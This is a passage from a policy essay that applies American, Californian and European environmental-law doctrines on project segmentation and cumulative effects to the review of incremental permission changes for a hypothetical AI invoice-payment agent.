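One explanation for the gaps is that most review triggers are tied to the model, while the companies that deploy agents change the tools and permissions. This explanation fits the American laws, the EU's compute test and most of the developers' frameworks. It doesn't fit the EU's high-risk rule, which applies to whole systems and treats a deployer who substantially modifies one as its provider. The invoice agent falls outside that rule because of its purpose, and would do so even if the company had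 built the model itself.

OpenAI's 2025 framework and the EU code also take account of tools and deployment, but the duties they impose fall on the model's developer, who often doesn't know what a customer has connected to the model. CERRE observes that a supplier with many customers may be unable to monitor all their uses, and that the Act appears to impose no direct duty on a customer to tell the original provider about a modification. The rules that cover a deployer's changes to tools and permissions are either limited to high-risk purposes or, like Singapore's, voluntary.

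### Why small changes are exempt

The drafters had practical reasons for leaving small changes alone. The European Commission notes that developers often make small iterative changes to models after release, and that it is hard to define which ones matter while understanding of the technology is still developing. For legal certainty, it chose to treat all versions from one training run as the same model. Its *General FAQ* presents the high threshold for companies that modify models as a balance between regulation and innovation, under which most fine-tuning brings no provider duties.

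CERRE also argues that providers and deployers might stop improving their systems if every improvement risked a new assessment. This is plausible, because even a change that reduces errors alters a system's performance and could raise the question of reassessment. Frequent reviews can also leave too little time for good ones, as Anthropic's experience with three-month evaluations suggests, and a clerk faced with frequent approval requests may stop reading them. The companies that make these arguments, and those that supported CERRE's work, would pay much of the cost of stricter rules, but that doesn't make the arguments wrong.

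These reasons justify letting a minor change go ahead without a full assessment. They are much weaker reasons for never reviewing the combined effect, because one review of seven changes takes less work than seven reviews and does not interfere with everyday updates. CERRE itself suggests that the Commission consider a periodic check on whether a series of updates, each too small to count, has together become a substantial modification. It proposes no interval and wants the Commission to weigh the extra burden on companies. The check would be part of the high-risk regime, so it would cover the recruitment agent but not the invoice agent.

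## When separate steps count as one project: the American rule against segmentation

Under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), an American agency usually starts with a short study called an environmental assessment. If the agency finds no significant impact, it can approve the project without preparing a full impact statement. An agency that divides a project can find each piece insignificant and never study the whole. Lawyers call this segmentation or piecemealing, and federal courts have ruled against it since the early 1970s. Their best-known test is independent utility, meaning whether a part would be worth doing without the others. The test works well for a road that exists only to serve a logging operation, but poorly for the invoice agent, because the permissions that together allow the fraud are each useful on their own.

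### The highway cases

The first disputes were over highways, which officials often divided into segments for innocent reasons. A 1976 note in the Duke Law Journal, *Appropriate Scope of an Environmental Impact Statement*, traces this practice to how officials planned and paid for roads. Planners began with the whole road system and then designed one stretch at a time. They also had to spend federal money within two years, and only on the stretch it was meant for.

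In the San Antonio Conservation Society's case, officials had divided an expressway into three sections, and the middle one crossed parkland. Federal law allowed a road through a park only if there was no "feasible and prudent" alternative. In 1971 a federal appeals court objected to the division because building the two end sections would make the destruction of more parkland inevitable. Once both ends were built, an official deciding on the middle section would have had few alternatives left.

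Two years later, in the Indian Lookout Alliance case, another appeals court turned this concern into a test. Federal highway rules told officials to assess a substantial length of road between "logical termini", or sensible end points. The court took this to mean that a section must have independent utility, and it ruled against a freeway section that did not end at any major point. Other courts soon applied the test to projects other than roads.

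The Duke note argues that the independent utility test was less simple than it looked. In its example, a lower court thought the government had wrongly separated the Wallisville Dam in Texas from a larger navigation and flood-control programme on the same river. The appeals court disagreed because Congress had relied on the dam's local benefits when it funded it. According to the note, either nobody could predict how a court would apply the test, or the appeals court had defined independent utility so generously that few projects would fail. The same worry applies to AI agents, since a manager can nearly always name some use for a new permission.

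### Proposals that are pending together

The U.S. Supreme Court considered this problem in *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976), in which environmental groups wanted a single impact statement for coal development across the Northern Great Plains. Federal officials had studied possible development in five states, according to a case summary by AASHTO, the association of American state highway officials. But the Court held that NEPA applies to proposals, and nobody had proposed a plan for developing the region as a whole. It added that an agency must consider several proposals together if they are pending at the same time and will have cumulative or synergistic (greater than the sum of the separate) effects on a region. The Court left agencies considerable discretion to decide when proposals met this test.

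The groups had argued for a broader duty. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *NEPA Off the Top*, they said NEPA required comprehensive planning whenever officials needed it to evaluate combined effects or to avoid accidentally closing off alternatives. Under that theory, combined effects alone could have been enough to require a joint review, but after *Kleppe* there also had to be proposals to review.

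In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, part of the President's office, issued regulations that listed three kinds of action for agencies to consider together: connected, cumulative and similar. An action was connected to others if it automatically triggered them and they might need impact statements, if it could not or would not proceed unless they came before or alongside it, or if they were interdependent parts of a larger action and depended on it for their justification. Cumulative actions had significant impacts when viewed with other proposed actions. Similar actions shared features, such as timing or location, that gave officials a reason to study them together. The council has since repealed these regulations, and the Supreme Court has told judges to defer more to agencies, but the cases decided under the regulations contain the most developed reasoning on when several steps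 are one project.

### A logging road and its timber

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, decided *Thomas v. Peterson* (1985) on the definition of connected actions. The US Forest Service planned a gravel road into a roadless part of a national forest in Idaho, where it wanted to sell timber. It assessed the road without the logging and found no significant impact. It approved two timber sales nine and sixteen months later, each with its own assessment that also found no significant impact. None of the assessments considered the road and the sales together.

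The court found that the sales could not proceed without the road and that the Forest Service would not have built the road without the sales. The agency's own documents showed this. In them, the agency described a "logging road", counted the timber as the road's benefit, and rejected the option of not building it because that would leave the timber out of reach. The agency mentioned other benefits but did not claim that they would justify the road.

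The Ninth Circuit therefore defined a segment as having independent utility if it is useful enough that the agency "might reasonably consider constructing only the segment in question". This is stricter than asking whether the segment has any use, since campers might have driven on the road even though nobody would have built it just for them.

The road and the sales also counted as cumulative actions. Two federal agencies and Idaho's fish and game department had warned that the road and sales together would wash sediment into the Salmon River, harming salmon and trout, and would destroy habitat of the endangered Rocky Mountain gray wolf. The court found that these warnings raised "substantial questions", which was enough to require a joint study without proof of the damage.

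The Forest Service offered to study the combined effects later, when it assessed the sales. The court thought that would be too late, because only timber sales could recover most of the road's cost. Suppose, with invented figures, that the road costs $10 million and the timber earns $8 million after logging costs. Officials who considered both together would see a $2 million loss and might do neither. Once the road is built, the $10 million is already spent, and selling the timber looks like a gain of $8 million. The Forest Service also argued that the sales were too uncertain to study. The court answered that sales certain enough to justify the road were certain enough to assess.

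Officials sometimes treated the first step as too minor to assess. In *Alpine Lakes Protection Society v. U.S. Forest Service*, summarised in the Environmental Law Reporter, the Forest Service had put a timber company's access road in a category exempt from assessment. The court held that the agency had to consider the logging when it decided whether the road needed a study. In another case, reported by the Environmental Law Reporter (1988), the Forest Service awarded contracts to rebuild a road before preparing the assessments. The court held that the assessments came too late and that the road and the timber sales were connected.

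### A first stage that can stand alone

Courts sometimes allowed an agency to review only the first part of a larger plan. In *Taxpayers Watchdog, Inc. v. Stanley* (1987), the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington that hears many challenges to federal agencies, considered a subway in Los Angeles. Planners had completed an impact statement for an 18.6-mile line, but the federal government cut transit funding in 1984, so they decided to start with the first four miles. A year later, a methane explosion on the longer route forced them to redesign the rest. A taxpayers' group argued that the government should not pay for the four miles until it had assessed the whole future system.

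The court considered four factors and found that the short line passed on each:

- **Logical end points.** The line connected the main railway station and the business district with a densely populated area, and joined other bus and rail routes.
- **Substantial independent utility.** It would cut travel time across the business district by a quarter, even if nobody extended it.
- **Alternatives kept open.** Planners were considering four different extensions and could also choose to build none.
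- **No irretrievable commitment of federal money to related projects.** The government could not fund an extension without a new review.

The court accepted that the planners had always seen the four miles as the start of a longer line, but this did not matter because the four miles made sense even if nothing followed. The court also thought transit officials needed flexibility to respond to events such as a loss of funding. A company could make the same argument for giving an agent one modest permission while hoping to add others later.

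### One pipeline, four applications

In the D.C. Circuit's *Delaware Riverkeeper Network v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2014), the parts were harder to separate. The Tennessee Gas Pipeline Company owned a line that carried gas from western Pennsylvania to New Jersey. The line's eastern half was almost entirely 24-inch pipe. Between 2010 and 2013, the company laid 30-inch pipe beside the old pipe along the whole eastern half, under four separate applications to the Commission.

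| Project | New pipe | Main dates |
|---|---|---|
| 300 Line | About 130 miles in eight sections | Approved May 2010, finished November 2011 |
| Northeast Supply Diversification | 6.8 miles | Application November 2010 |
| Northeast Upgrade | 40 miles in five sections | Application March 2011, approved May 2012 |
| MPP | 7.9 miles | Application December 2011 |

The 300 Line project left seven gaps in the new pipe, and the later projects filled them. The commission reviewed each project separately. It found no significant impact from the Northeast Upgrade without considering the other three projects. The environmental groups that sued said the Northeast Upgrade had cleared 265 acres of forest, and the four projects together had permanently deforested 628 acres.

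The new sections were clearly physically connected. Gas entered at one end and passed through every one of them on its way to New Jersey, and the eastern half had no branches. No customer took gas from the Northeast Upgrade's sections alone.

The company's pricing showed that the two projects were financially connected. The 300 Line project added 350,000 dekatherms of daily capacity with 130 miles of pipe, or about 2,700 per mile. (A dekatherm is roughly 1,000 cubic feet of gas.) The Northeast Upgrade added 636,000 with only 40 miles, or about 15,900 per mile, and cost much less than it would have without the earlier work. The company asked to combine the costs of the two projects when it set its rates. It had also agreed to adjust one 300 Line customer's rate if it built a later project that met certain conditions.

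The projects also overlapped in time. The 300 Line project was under construction when the company applied for the Northeast Upgrade. The commission's review of the upgrade overlapped with its review of the Northeast Supply Diversification project for about six months and with its review of the MPP project for another six.

The commission argued that it could choose any end points for a project if "one terminus is no more logical than another". The D.C. Circuit replied that this reasoning would have let the commission approve the pipeline in one-mile or even "one-foot sections". The commission also argued that each project had independent utility because customers had signed contracts for its capacity. But the commission's own policy required companies to find customers before they built, so that existing customers would not subsidise the work. A company could have found customers for the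 extra capacity from a hundred yards of pipe, so the contracts did not show that the projects were independent.

The company said that when it began the 300 Line project, it did not know it would upgrade the whole eastern half. The court accepted that this might be true, but considered what the commission could see by the time it reviewed the Northeast Upgrade. A finding of segmentation therefore did not require proof that anyone had planned to avoid a review. This matters for agents because their access often grows without a plan.

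The court put great weight on timing. It said that if the 300 Line project had been in service for a decade before the commission considered the Northeast Upgrade, the gap would have supported the conclusion that the projects were independent.

Judge Brown agreed that the commission had failed to analyse the cumulative impacts of the four projects, but would not have ruled on segmentation. Several of the projects were already complete, so the ruling could only lead to a better analysis of their combined impacts. She also noted that the groups had raised segmentation late and that there was little case law on gas pipelines. Judge Silberman joined the main opinion because of its emphasis on timing, but thought Brown had a good point that cumulative impact was the stronger ground, so two of the three judges preferred that ground.

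In *Clogging the Pipeline*, a student comment in the American University Law Review, Rigney (2015) argues that the court misapplied its own test. The 300 Line project was in service before the Northeast Upgrade existed, which shows that it could operate without the upgrade. The upgrade supplied a different combination of customers, and when the company applied, it was uncertain whether the commission would approve it. In Rigney's view, one project can take advantage of another's efficiencies without depending on it. The objection is fair because almost any later investment in a system benefits from earlier ones. But it is stronger evidence for the independence of the 300 Line project than for that of the upgrade, which owed its low cost to the earlier pipe.

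Rigney also argues that the four projects never met *Kleppe*'s requirement that they be proposals at the same time. That is true of the 300 Line project, which the commission had already approved, but the argument is hard to reconcile with the two periods when the commission was reviewing the upgrade and another of the projects at once. Rigney's practical concern is that wider reviews would delay pipelines, when a full NEPA process can already take two or three years.

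### Why mutual benefit is not enough

The commission had relied on the D.C. Circuit's *Coalition on Sensible Transportation Inc v. Dole* (1987). In that case, Maryland officials planned to widen about 16 miles of a congested motorway near Washington. They assessed five interchanges with the widening but had already planned others separately. Local groups argued that the others belonged in the same assessment because they would help traffic move along the wider road.

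The court disagreed. Each part of a road network helps traffic on many others, so if mutual benefit were enough to make two projects one, no part would ever have independent utility. The proper question was whether one project would serve a significant purpose even if the other was never built. The interchanges would reduce local congestion even without the widening, which would also help on its own.

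The groups also said that widening the road would restrict the alternatives for later projects. The D.C. Circuit replied that this is always true to some extent, because planners of later roads must account for existing traffic. The restriction becomes a strong reason for joint review only when one project effectively commits officials to another. The court gave the example of a two-lane road between two cities. If officials widen half of its length to four lanes, widening the other half becomes so worthwhile that any sensible official will approve it.

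In 2014 the court distinguished the pipeline case from the motorway case because traffic can enter and leave a motorway at many points, while all the gas in the eastern half of the pipeline passed through every new section.

### The factors applied to the invoice agent

An agent's permissions look more like a road network than a pipeline. Access to supplier records, for example, helps the agent draft payments, answer suppliers and find duplicate invoices. Under the 1987 ruling, this mutual benefit would not make the permissions one project. The table uses the stricter test from *Thomas v. Peterson* of whether the company might reasonably have made this change alone.

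| Step | Worth doing alone? | Earlier step it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read supplier records | Yes, it helps the agent spot errors | None |
| 2. Pay up to €500 unapproved | Yes, it saves the clerk's time | None |
| 3. Raise the limit to €2,000 | No, it only extends an existing rule | Step 2 |
| 4. Email suppliers | Yes, it settles queries | None |
| 5. Edit supplier records | Yes, if the agent can read them | Step 1 |
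| 6. Use a stronger model | Yes, it makes fewer mistakes | None |
| 7. Run overnight with helper agents | Only partly, since without unapproved payments it mostly produces drafts for the morning | Steps 2 and 3 |

Four of the seven steps stand alone, while steps 3, 5 and 7 rely on earlier ones, so the suspicion that independent utility would let nearly every step through is only partly right. But the test joins the wrong steps. It connects editing records with reading them, and the higher payment limit with the lower one, while the fraud requires steps 2 and 5 together. The usual test treats those two permissions as independent because a company might reasonably want either one without the other. It might want the agent to keep supplier records up to date while a clerk still approved every payment, or to make small payments to accounts that it could not change.

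Independent utility measures how the parts serve their owner's purpose, but harm can come from using the parts in a different way. The company uses the agent's permissions in many combinations, while the fraud uses them in a single sequence: an email arrives, the agent changes the account, and the money leaves.

The other factors from the subway case catch even fewer of these steps. Logical end points do help with step 3, because there is no natural reason to stop at €500 rather than €600. The "one-foot sections" reply would therefore apply to a manager who raised the limit by €100 a month and called each rise minor. But there is a natural boundary between reading a record and editing one, and another between drafting a payment and sending it. Such a boundary is a reason to review sections of a highway separately, whereas for an agent it marks the point where the risk changes most and a new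 review is most useful.

The remaining two factors are whether a step closes off alternatives and whether it commits money to further steps. Formally, none of the seven steps does either, because a manager can withdraw a permission in minutes. But the company may give the clerk other work after step 2, and it would then have to find someone to approve payments if it wanted to bring back approval for every one. That makes step 2 harder to reverse and step 3 more attractive, much as widening half a road makes it more attractive to widen the other half, but it does not commit anyone to step 5. Both factors also measure commitment to more building rather than the permanence of the damage, so they leave out the risk that a payment to a fraudster may be impossible to recover.

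The evidence used in the pipeline ruling offers more practical help. In its pricing documents, the pipeline company justified the upgrade by pointing to what it had already built. The manager justified treating changes as minor in the same way, calling step 3 minor because "the rule exists already" and step 5 minor because the agent "already reads the same records". A company could take any such reason as a sign that the new change is connected to the earlier one and should not count as minor by itself. For step 5, this would again point to step 1 rather than step 2. But a reviewer who then looked at everything the agent could do, rather than only at the connected steps, would probably notice the unapproved payments.

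Timing would also help in this case, though unreliably. The seven changes took nine months, about as long as the pipeline reviews, and steps 2 and 5 were four months apart. Under *Kleppe*, the short gaps would not matter, because the company put each change into effect before the manager considered the next, so no two proposals were pending together. The D.C. Circuit was more flexible and counted a project that was already under construction. But if the company had waited three years before step 5, a court following the same reasoning might well have found the changes independent, even though the agent would have ended up with the same powers. A long gap is evidence that nobody split a single plan, but not that the combination is safe.

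### Judging steps by their combined effect

Under a test of combined effect, a reviewer would check whether the new permission, together with the others, makes possible a serious harm that none of them allows alone. At step 5 it does. The manager's reasons, the permission's usefulness and the time since step 2 don't matter. The Duke note similarly proposed in 1976 that the scope of an impact statement should depend on how the impacts of the parts are interrelated. Judges Brown and Silberman preferred the cumulative-impact ground, which also suggests that judges can find a ruling on combined effects easier to defend than one on where a project ends.

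The 1978 definition of cumulative actions would not be enough as written, because it covered actions viewed with "other proposed actions", and by month 6 the unapproved payments were no longer a proposal. A company that borrowed the definition would have to extend it to permissions the agent already holds. Courts could still require an agency to count past actions when it analysed the cumulative impact of a new one, but that is a separate duty with its own methods.

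It would also need someone who could recognise the dangerous combination. Independent utility is easier to apply, because the manager who requests a permission knows what it is for. Recognising combined effects may require knowledge that only other people have, such as the staff who handle payment fraud. In the Idaho case, wildlife agencies supplied that knowledge, and the court required only that they raise substantial questions. A similar rule for agents could require a review whenever the finance or security staff raised a plausible way for two permissions to combine badly. The company's policy gives these staff no such role, and the manager has no duty to tell them about step 5.

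The test could also trigger too many reviews. Spera's data suggest that an agent's permissions often interact. If every interaction required a review, staff would soon treat the reviews as a formality. The test becomes manageable only if the company first decides which outcomes it wants to prevent, such as paying an account that no person has checked, and then looks for combinations of permissions that lead to them. Independent utility has its faults, but it does not require anyone to imagine the harm in advance, and it would at least stop a manager from raising the payment limit in a series of minor steps.

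Neither test would have helped much in month 2, when the company first let the agent pay invoices without approval, because nobody had yet proposed letting it edit bank details. The D.C. Circuit confirmed that NEPA did not require agencies to review projects nobody had proposed.

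## Foreseeable expansion and project splitting in California and Europe

Under the California Environmental Quality Act, courts require an agency to assess a later expansion together with the first step if the expansion is a foreseeable result of that step and would change its scope or effects. This applies even if nobody has formally proposed the expansion. The European Court of Justice (CJEU) reasons from the purpose of assessment that nobody may avoid it by dividing up works whose combined effects are significant. For the invoice agent, the Californian test is most useful at the first review, provided the company has written down its plans. The European reasoning is more useful at step 5, when the agent gains permission to edit bank details.

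### A building bought for later

In 1985 the University of California bought an office building in Laurel Heights, a San Francisco neighbourhood, to relieve a crowded medical campus. It planned to move pharmacy research there, including work with toxic chemicals and radioactive substances. Tenants occupied all but about 100,000 of the building's 354,000 square feet. The university's environmental impact report covered only the move into the free space, although the rest might become available as early as 1990.

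In *Laurel Heights Improvement Assn. v. Regents of University of California*, the regents, who govern the university, argued that they need not assess a use they had not formally approved. The California Supreme Court rejected this argument in a unanimous opinion by Justice Eagleson (1988), because a report that comes after approval can only justify a decision already made. The court held that a report must analyse a future expansion if it is "a reasonably foreseeable consequence of the initial project" and is likely to change the scope or nature of that project or its environmental effects.

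The university's own papers showed that the first condition was met. In the draft report, the university acknowledged that it would occupy the whole building. It estimated that the number of people there would rise from 460 to 860. Committee minutes and a newsletter from the chancellor both described the whole site as a future biomedical research facility. In a private letter, the chancellor had promised at least 80 per cent of the building to departments working mainly on such research. The regents replied that none of these officials could approve the plan, but Eagleson thought the substance of the evidence mattered more than its source.

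The court said a general account of the likely uses and effects would be enough. The university did not have to predict exactly how it would use each floor, or discuss ideas that were only "a gleam in a planner's eye". If an expansion was too uncertain to include, the agency would have to assess it before approving it.

### Foreseeable, but not a consequence

A project can be easy to foresee without being a consequence of the project under review. The California Court of Appeal's decision in *Banning Ranch Conservancy v. City of Newport Beach* (2012) depended on this distinction. The city wanted to build a park beside Banning Ranch, about 400 acres of mostly undeveloped land where a company proposed 1,375 homes, shops and a resort hotel. The park's access road would cross the company's land along the route of the development's future main road.

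The city agreed to build the access road along the company's route, widen the nearby highway and install a traffic signal. It expected the park to generate 173 vehicle trips a day, well below the minimum of 3,200 needed to justify the signal. A state transport official wrote that the main reason for the signal was the housing development. The city still left the development out of the park's impact report, and a conservation group sued.

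The court agreed that the development was foreseeable, and even imminent, and that it would transform the access road, doubling its lanes and bringing thousands of cars. But it did not accept that the homes were a consequence of the park, and it called the access road only a "baby step" towards the development. The company had proposed the homes first, so the city was not building the park to attract them. The city's general plan also called for the main road even if Banning Ranch stayed open space.

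The court sorted the earlier rulings into rough groups. Agencies had split projects improperly when the first project was meant to start a later one, or when the first project legally required or practically presumed another action. Agencies could review projects separately if the projects had different proponents, served different purposes or could go ahead independently. In most of these cases, it helps to ask whether the later project would probably happen without the earlier one.

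The judges admitted that the law "gets murky" here. Some courts had used circular reasoning, finding no improper splitting because there were two separate projects. The judges also accepted that the park could have done so much of the development's work that the two became one project, but they didn't say how much would be enough. Another Californian court, in a case about a shop and a road realignment, had asked whether two actions will proceed independently, rather than whether they could. This distinction would make a large difference for AI agents, because a company can almost always grant one permission without another, even when it has no intention of doing so.

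In *Aptos Council v. County of Santa Cruz* (2017), the California Court of Appeal applied the same distinction to changes in rules. The county was modernising its planning code, and its staff kept lists of the amendments they had finished, scheduled or begun. A residents' group challenged three of them. One let officials approve small departures from building standards countywide, another relaxed limits on hotels, and the third made it easier to approve unusual signs. For each amendment, the county had found either that it would not significantly affect the environment or that the law exempted it.

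The court accepted that the reforms were foreseeable and might affect one another's scope. But relaxing the hotel rules was not a consequence of relaxing the sign rules, even though the county was doing both at once. The group argued that all three served one objective, but the court found that objective, "modernising the code", too vague to unite them. It also thought reviewing the whole reform would be meaningless while the county was still deciding what to change. The county would have to consider cumulative effects when it reviewed later reforms.

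That answer is reasonable for signs and hotels, which have little to do with each other, but less reassuring for a company whose stated objective is to "automate accounts payable". A court following *Aptos* might find that objective just as vague and the separate permissions just as independent, even though some of them are dangerous together.

### Splitting and the purpose of assessment in Europe

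The EU has required environmental assessments since the 1980s through a directive, a law that member states must implement in their own legislation. Countries must assess projects likely to have significant environmental effects because of their nature, size or location. Some kinds of project, such as motorways, always need an assessment. For others, a country can decide case by case or set thresholds.

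In *Commission of the European Communities v Ireland* (1999), the European Court of Justice considered whether Ireland's thresholds for requiring an assessment were lawful. Ireland required one for peat extraction at 50 hectares, land reclamation at 100 and new forestry at 70. The forestry rule counted any adjacent land that the same applicant had planted in the previous three years. But different developers could plant next to one another without an assessment if each stayed below 70 hectares.

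Small works had added up in the Burren, a limestone landscape rich in rare plants and archaeological remains. A survey had found 59 new reclamation sites covering 256 hectares, an average of just over four hectares each. Ireland pointed out that this was a small part of the Burren's 30,000 hectares, but the Court found that the works together were likely to have significant effects, and nobody had assessed any of them. Nobody in Ireland had ever assessed a peat extraction project either, although machines had greatly increased the amount that small producers dug.

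The Court ruled that Ireland had to prevent developers from defeating the directive's objective by splitting projects. It rejected a related complaint about sheep farming because the European Commission had shown that the farming had grown without restraint, but not that it counted as a "project" under the directive. Similarly, a review rule that applied only to changes would not cover autonomy that grew because the clerk had stopped reading the agent's drafts.

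Ireland later lowered its thresholds for forestry and peat, according to a summary by the UN Food and Agriculture Organization. The European Commission has since decided to take Ireland back to court over its compliance with the assessment directive, and peat extraction is again one of the issues.

The CJEU's *Ecologistas en Acción-CODA v Ayuntamiento de Madrid* (2008) concerned a more obvious case of project splitting. Madrid had split the rebuilding of almost all of its M-30 ring road into 15 sub-projects. Regional rules required an assessment for work on more than five kilometres of existing road, and only one sub-project exceeded that length. By some estimates, the whole scheme would increase traffic by nearly 25 per cent.

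The Court told the Spanish judges to decide whether the sub-projects belonged together by considering their proximity, similarities and interactions. It also rejected the city's argument that the works should benefit the environment, because a project's expected benefits don't decide whether it needs an assessment. A manager who calls a new model harmless because it makes fewer mistakes makes much the same argument as the city. The ruling came too late to help much in Madrid, where the road was almost complete, as Transport & Environment's *even urban road projects must have environmental assessment* reported.

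A national border can also divide a project. In the CJEU's *Umweltanwalt von Kärnten v Kärntner Landesregierung* (2009), an Italian company planned a power line with about 41 kilometres in Italy and 7.4 in Austria. The directive required an assessment for such lines above 15 kilometres. The Austrian province of Carinthia counted only the Austrian part and decided that no assessment was necessary. The Court held that Austria had to count the whole line when deciding whether an assessment was required, even though it would assess the project only within its own territory.

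Neighbouring applications from one company can be lawful. In *Regione Puglia* (2022), a company had applied for four permits to search for oil and gas in adjoining areas of the Adriatic. Italian law limited each permit to 750 square kilometres, but the Court allowed the same company to hold several. It added that authorities may need to consider the combined effects to prevent circumvention. The European Commission's *Environmental Impact Assessment of Projects* (2022), a collection of the Court's rulings, reproduces this passage. A company could likewise give an agent several narrow permissions instead of one broad one, as long as someone examined what they allowed together.

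### A bridge without roads and two housing sites

English courts apply rules derived from the same directive, and two of their cases show how much depends on the facts. In *Ashchurch Rural Parish Council v Tewkesbury Borough Council* (2023), a council had approved a railway bridge intended to open up land for housing, although no roads yet led to the bridge. Officials had advised councillors to count the benefits of the future housing but not its harms. The Court of Appeal quashed the permission, partly because the council had not properly considered whether the bridge was part of a larger project.

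In *Wingfield v Canterbury City Council* (2019), by contrast, the High Court let a council treat two housing developments as separate projects. The judge considered whether they had a common owner or promoter, whether the council was deciding on them together, whether they depended on each other to function, and whether each could stand alone as a project. People could live in either group of houses without the other, whereas the bridge had little use without later building.

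The bridge case can be used to check the business case for an agent. If a company justifies buying the invoice agent by the wages it will save once payments no longer need approval, the first review should also cover the risks of unapproved payments.

### When the threshold itself is unlawful

European judges can also strike down a country's threshold if it would in practice exempt a whole class of projects in advance, unless all the exempted projects, viewed as a whole, are unlikely to have significant effects. Such a threshold exceeds the country's discretion even if nobody has split a project.

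In *Salzburger Flughafen GmbH v Umweltsenat* (2013), the CJEU considered an Austrian rule that required an environmental assessment of changes to an airport only if they would add at least 20,000 aircraft movements a year. Salzburg's airport built an additional terminal in 2003 and 2004, then applied to expand onto about 210,000 square metres for hangars, warehouses and parking. Neither project had to be assessed under the rule. The Court found the threshold unlawful because small and medium-sized airports would never reach it. The threshold also measured only traffic, although the airport was next to a city and the directive required attention to densely populated areas.

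The Court added that the finished terminal might have to be assessed together with the later expansion, and left that decision to the Austrian judges. It also held that when a national threshold is unlawful, the directive's own duties apply directly, so an airport could not rely on having stayed below the threshold.

In 2023 the Court applied similar reasoning to a building project in Vienna's historic centre, a World Heritage site. Austria required assessments only for urban developments above 15 hectares of land and 150,000 square metres of floor space, which few projects in an old city centre could reach. Countries may still set thresholds below which a project needs neither an assessment nor an individual check, but they must take the project's nature and location into account.

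### Whether intent matters

Neither system requires proof that anyone meant to evade a review. In California, an intention to expand is important evidence because it helps show that the expansion is foreseeable and that the first project exists to prepare for it, but the court in *Laurel Heights* did not need to find bad faith.

Ireland argued in 1999 that the Commission had not proved that anyone had abused the thresholds. The European Court of Justice answered that the wording of the Irish law was itself the fault, so the Commission did not have to wait for harm. That case concerned a government's rules rather than one developer's conduct. The Madrid case came closer to the second question. The city insisted that it had never intended to avoid the directive, but the CJEU gave the Spanish judges a test that did not depend on motive. Although the Court used the word "circumvented", which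 suggests a deliberate trick, its Irish forestry example involved separate developers who each stayed within the limit.

### What the first review could have foreseen

The Californian test would apply before the company made any of the seven changes, and the result would depend largely on what the company's files contained. The table lists documents that would make each step foreseeable and discusses whether the step would also be a consequence of approving the original agent.

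| Step | Evidence that would make it foreseeable | A consequence of the first approval? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read supplier records | A design note about matching invoices to suppliers | Yes, accurate drafts depend on it |
| 2. Pay up to €500 unapproved | A business case that counts the clerk's hours as savings | Yes, if drafting was a trial for paying |
| 3. Raise the limit to €2,000 | A schedule of rising limits | Yes, if step 2 was already planned |
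| 4. Email suppliers | A request for an account that can send mail | Probably, since drafting raises queries |
| 5. Edit supplier records | A request for write access, or a product plan that includes record-keeping | Doubtful, since it is a separate task |
| 6. Use a stronger model | The retirement date of the current model | Yes, because the company chose to depend on that model |
| 7. Run overnight with helper agents | A target for clearing invoices by morning | Yes, if the company approved the agent to clear a backlog |

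Step 6 shows how the two conditions differ. The supplier's release of a stronger model is foreseeable, but it would happen even if this company didn't use an agent. The invoice agent moves to that model only because the company built the agent on the supplier's service.

Steps 2, 5, 6 and 7 would also meet the second condition, since each changes what the agent does or how it might fail. If a roadmap had listed payments without approval and changes to bank details, the first reviewers could have considered the two together before the agent could do either. None of the other tests discussed so far would have revealed the risk that early. But step 5, which makes the fraud possible, is the hardest to call a consequence.

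The test also depends on records that a team may not keep. The University of California produced letters and minutes because it was planning a building. A manager who adds permissions whenever the backlog grows may have no roadmap, and a team that knows about the test has a reason not to write one. Access requests are harder to avoid than roadmaps, so reviewers can also use them as evidence. If the agent's first job was only to draft payments but its original login could already edit supplier records, the reviewers would have grounds to ask why.

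In California, an expansion that nobody could foresee still needs its own assessment before approval. The company's policy doesn't guarantee one, because the manager can call step 5 minor when it is proposed.

### What the European reasoning adds at step 5

The reasoning in the European cases correctly links steps 2 and 5, which affect the same payment system and interact closely. In the Madrid case, proximity and interaction were reasons to consider works together. Under the Salzburg ruling, step 2 could count even though it was already in place. In a case about exploratory drilling, reproduced in the European Commission's collection, the Court also held that authorities must consider a project jointly with others, including projects of a different kind. Editing a record and sending a payment would therefore not be exempt from joint review just because they are different activities.

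Someone would still have to recognise that the combined effect was significant, a judgement that the Court mostly leaves to national authorities and judges.

The rule on thresholds gives a company a simpler check. An auditor could count how many changes to all its agents triggered a review in the past year. If none did, the auditor would ask whether all the changes together could cause serious harm. If they could, the definition of "major change" would be too narrow, whatever the reasons for each decision. The auditor could also object to a threshold that measured only size. A €2,000 limit leaves out who controls the destination account, just as Austria's count of aircraft movements left out the city beside the airport.

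These environmental disputes reached court because someone outside the project objected. A neighbourhood association brought the Laurel Heights case, an environmental group challenged Madrid's road, and public environmental officials contested the Austrian projects. The invoice agent has no such outside objectors, because the suppliers who could lose money if it pays a stranger don't know that it can now change their bank details.

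## How cumulative effects are assessed

Two unrelated projects with different owners can harm the same river. The rule against segmentation doesn't cover this, because nobody has split a project. In a cumulative effects assessment, the assessor starts with the river, adds up everything that affects its fish, whoever is responsible, and considers whether the fish can survive the total. For the invoice agent, this method links the unapproved payments of step 2 to the editable bank details of step 5, a link that the test of independent utility missed. But environmental assessors have mostly used the method badly, and some of the reasons would also apply inside a company.

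### Counting other people's projects

The 1978 American regulations defined a cumulative impact as the effect of an action "when added to other past, present, and reasonably foreseeable future actions", no matter who takes them. The same regulations defined cumulative actions more narrowly, covering only proposals, and required an agency to study them together in one document. If projects had cumulative impacts but were not cumulative actions, the agency could review its own project alone, as long as it counted the harm from the others when judging how serious the result would be. American agencies have since moved away from this duty, but other countries still use the methods developed for it.

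The broader definition suits the invoice agent, because it counts the unapproved payments as a past action that affects the same money.

In *Grand Canyon Trust v. FAA* (2002), a case against the Federal Aviation Administration, the D.C. Circuit listed what an agency must identify in a meaningful analysis. The D.C. Circuit applied the list again in its 2014 pipeline ruling:

1. the area in which the project will have effects
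2. the effects expected there from the project
3. other past, present, proposed and reasonably foreseeable actions that affect the same area
4. the effects of those other actions
5. the overall effect if all of these accumulate

The energy commission's assessment of the pipeline upgrade failed this test. According to the environmental groups, the commission identified ten existing or proposed pipelines within fifty miles, five of them connected or next to the upgrade. But it wrote only that the connected projects were "not expected to significantly contribute to cumulative impacts", and it excluded one of the company's own projects for being at least 25 miles away. It listed other projects without estimating their effects on the forests and wetlands, or the total effect.

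### The method step by step

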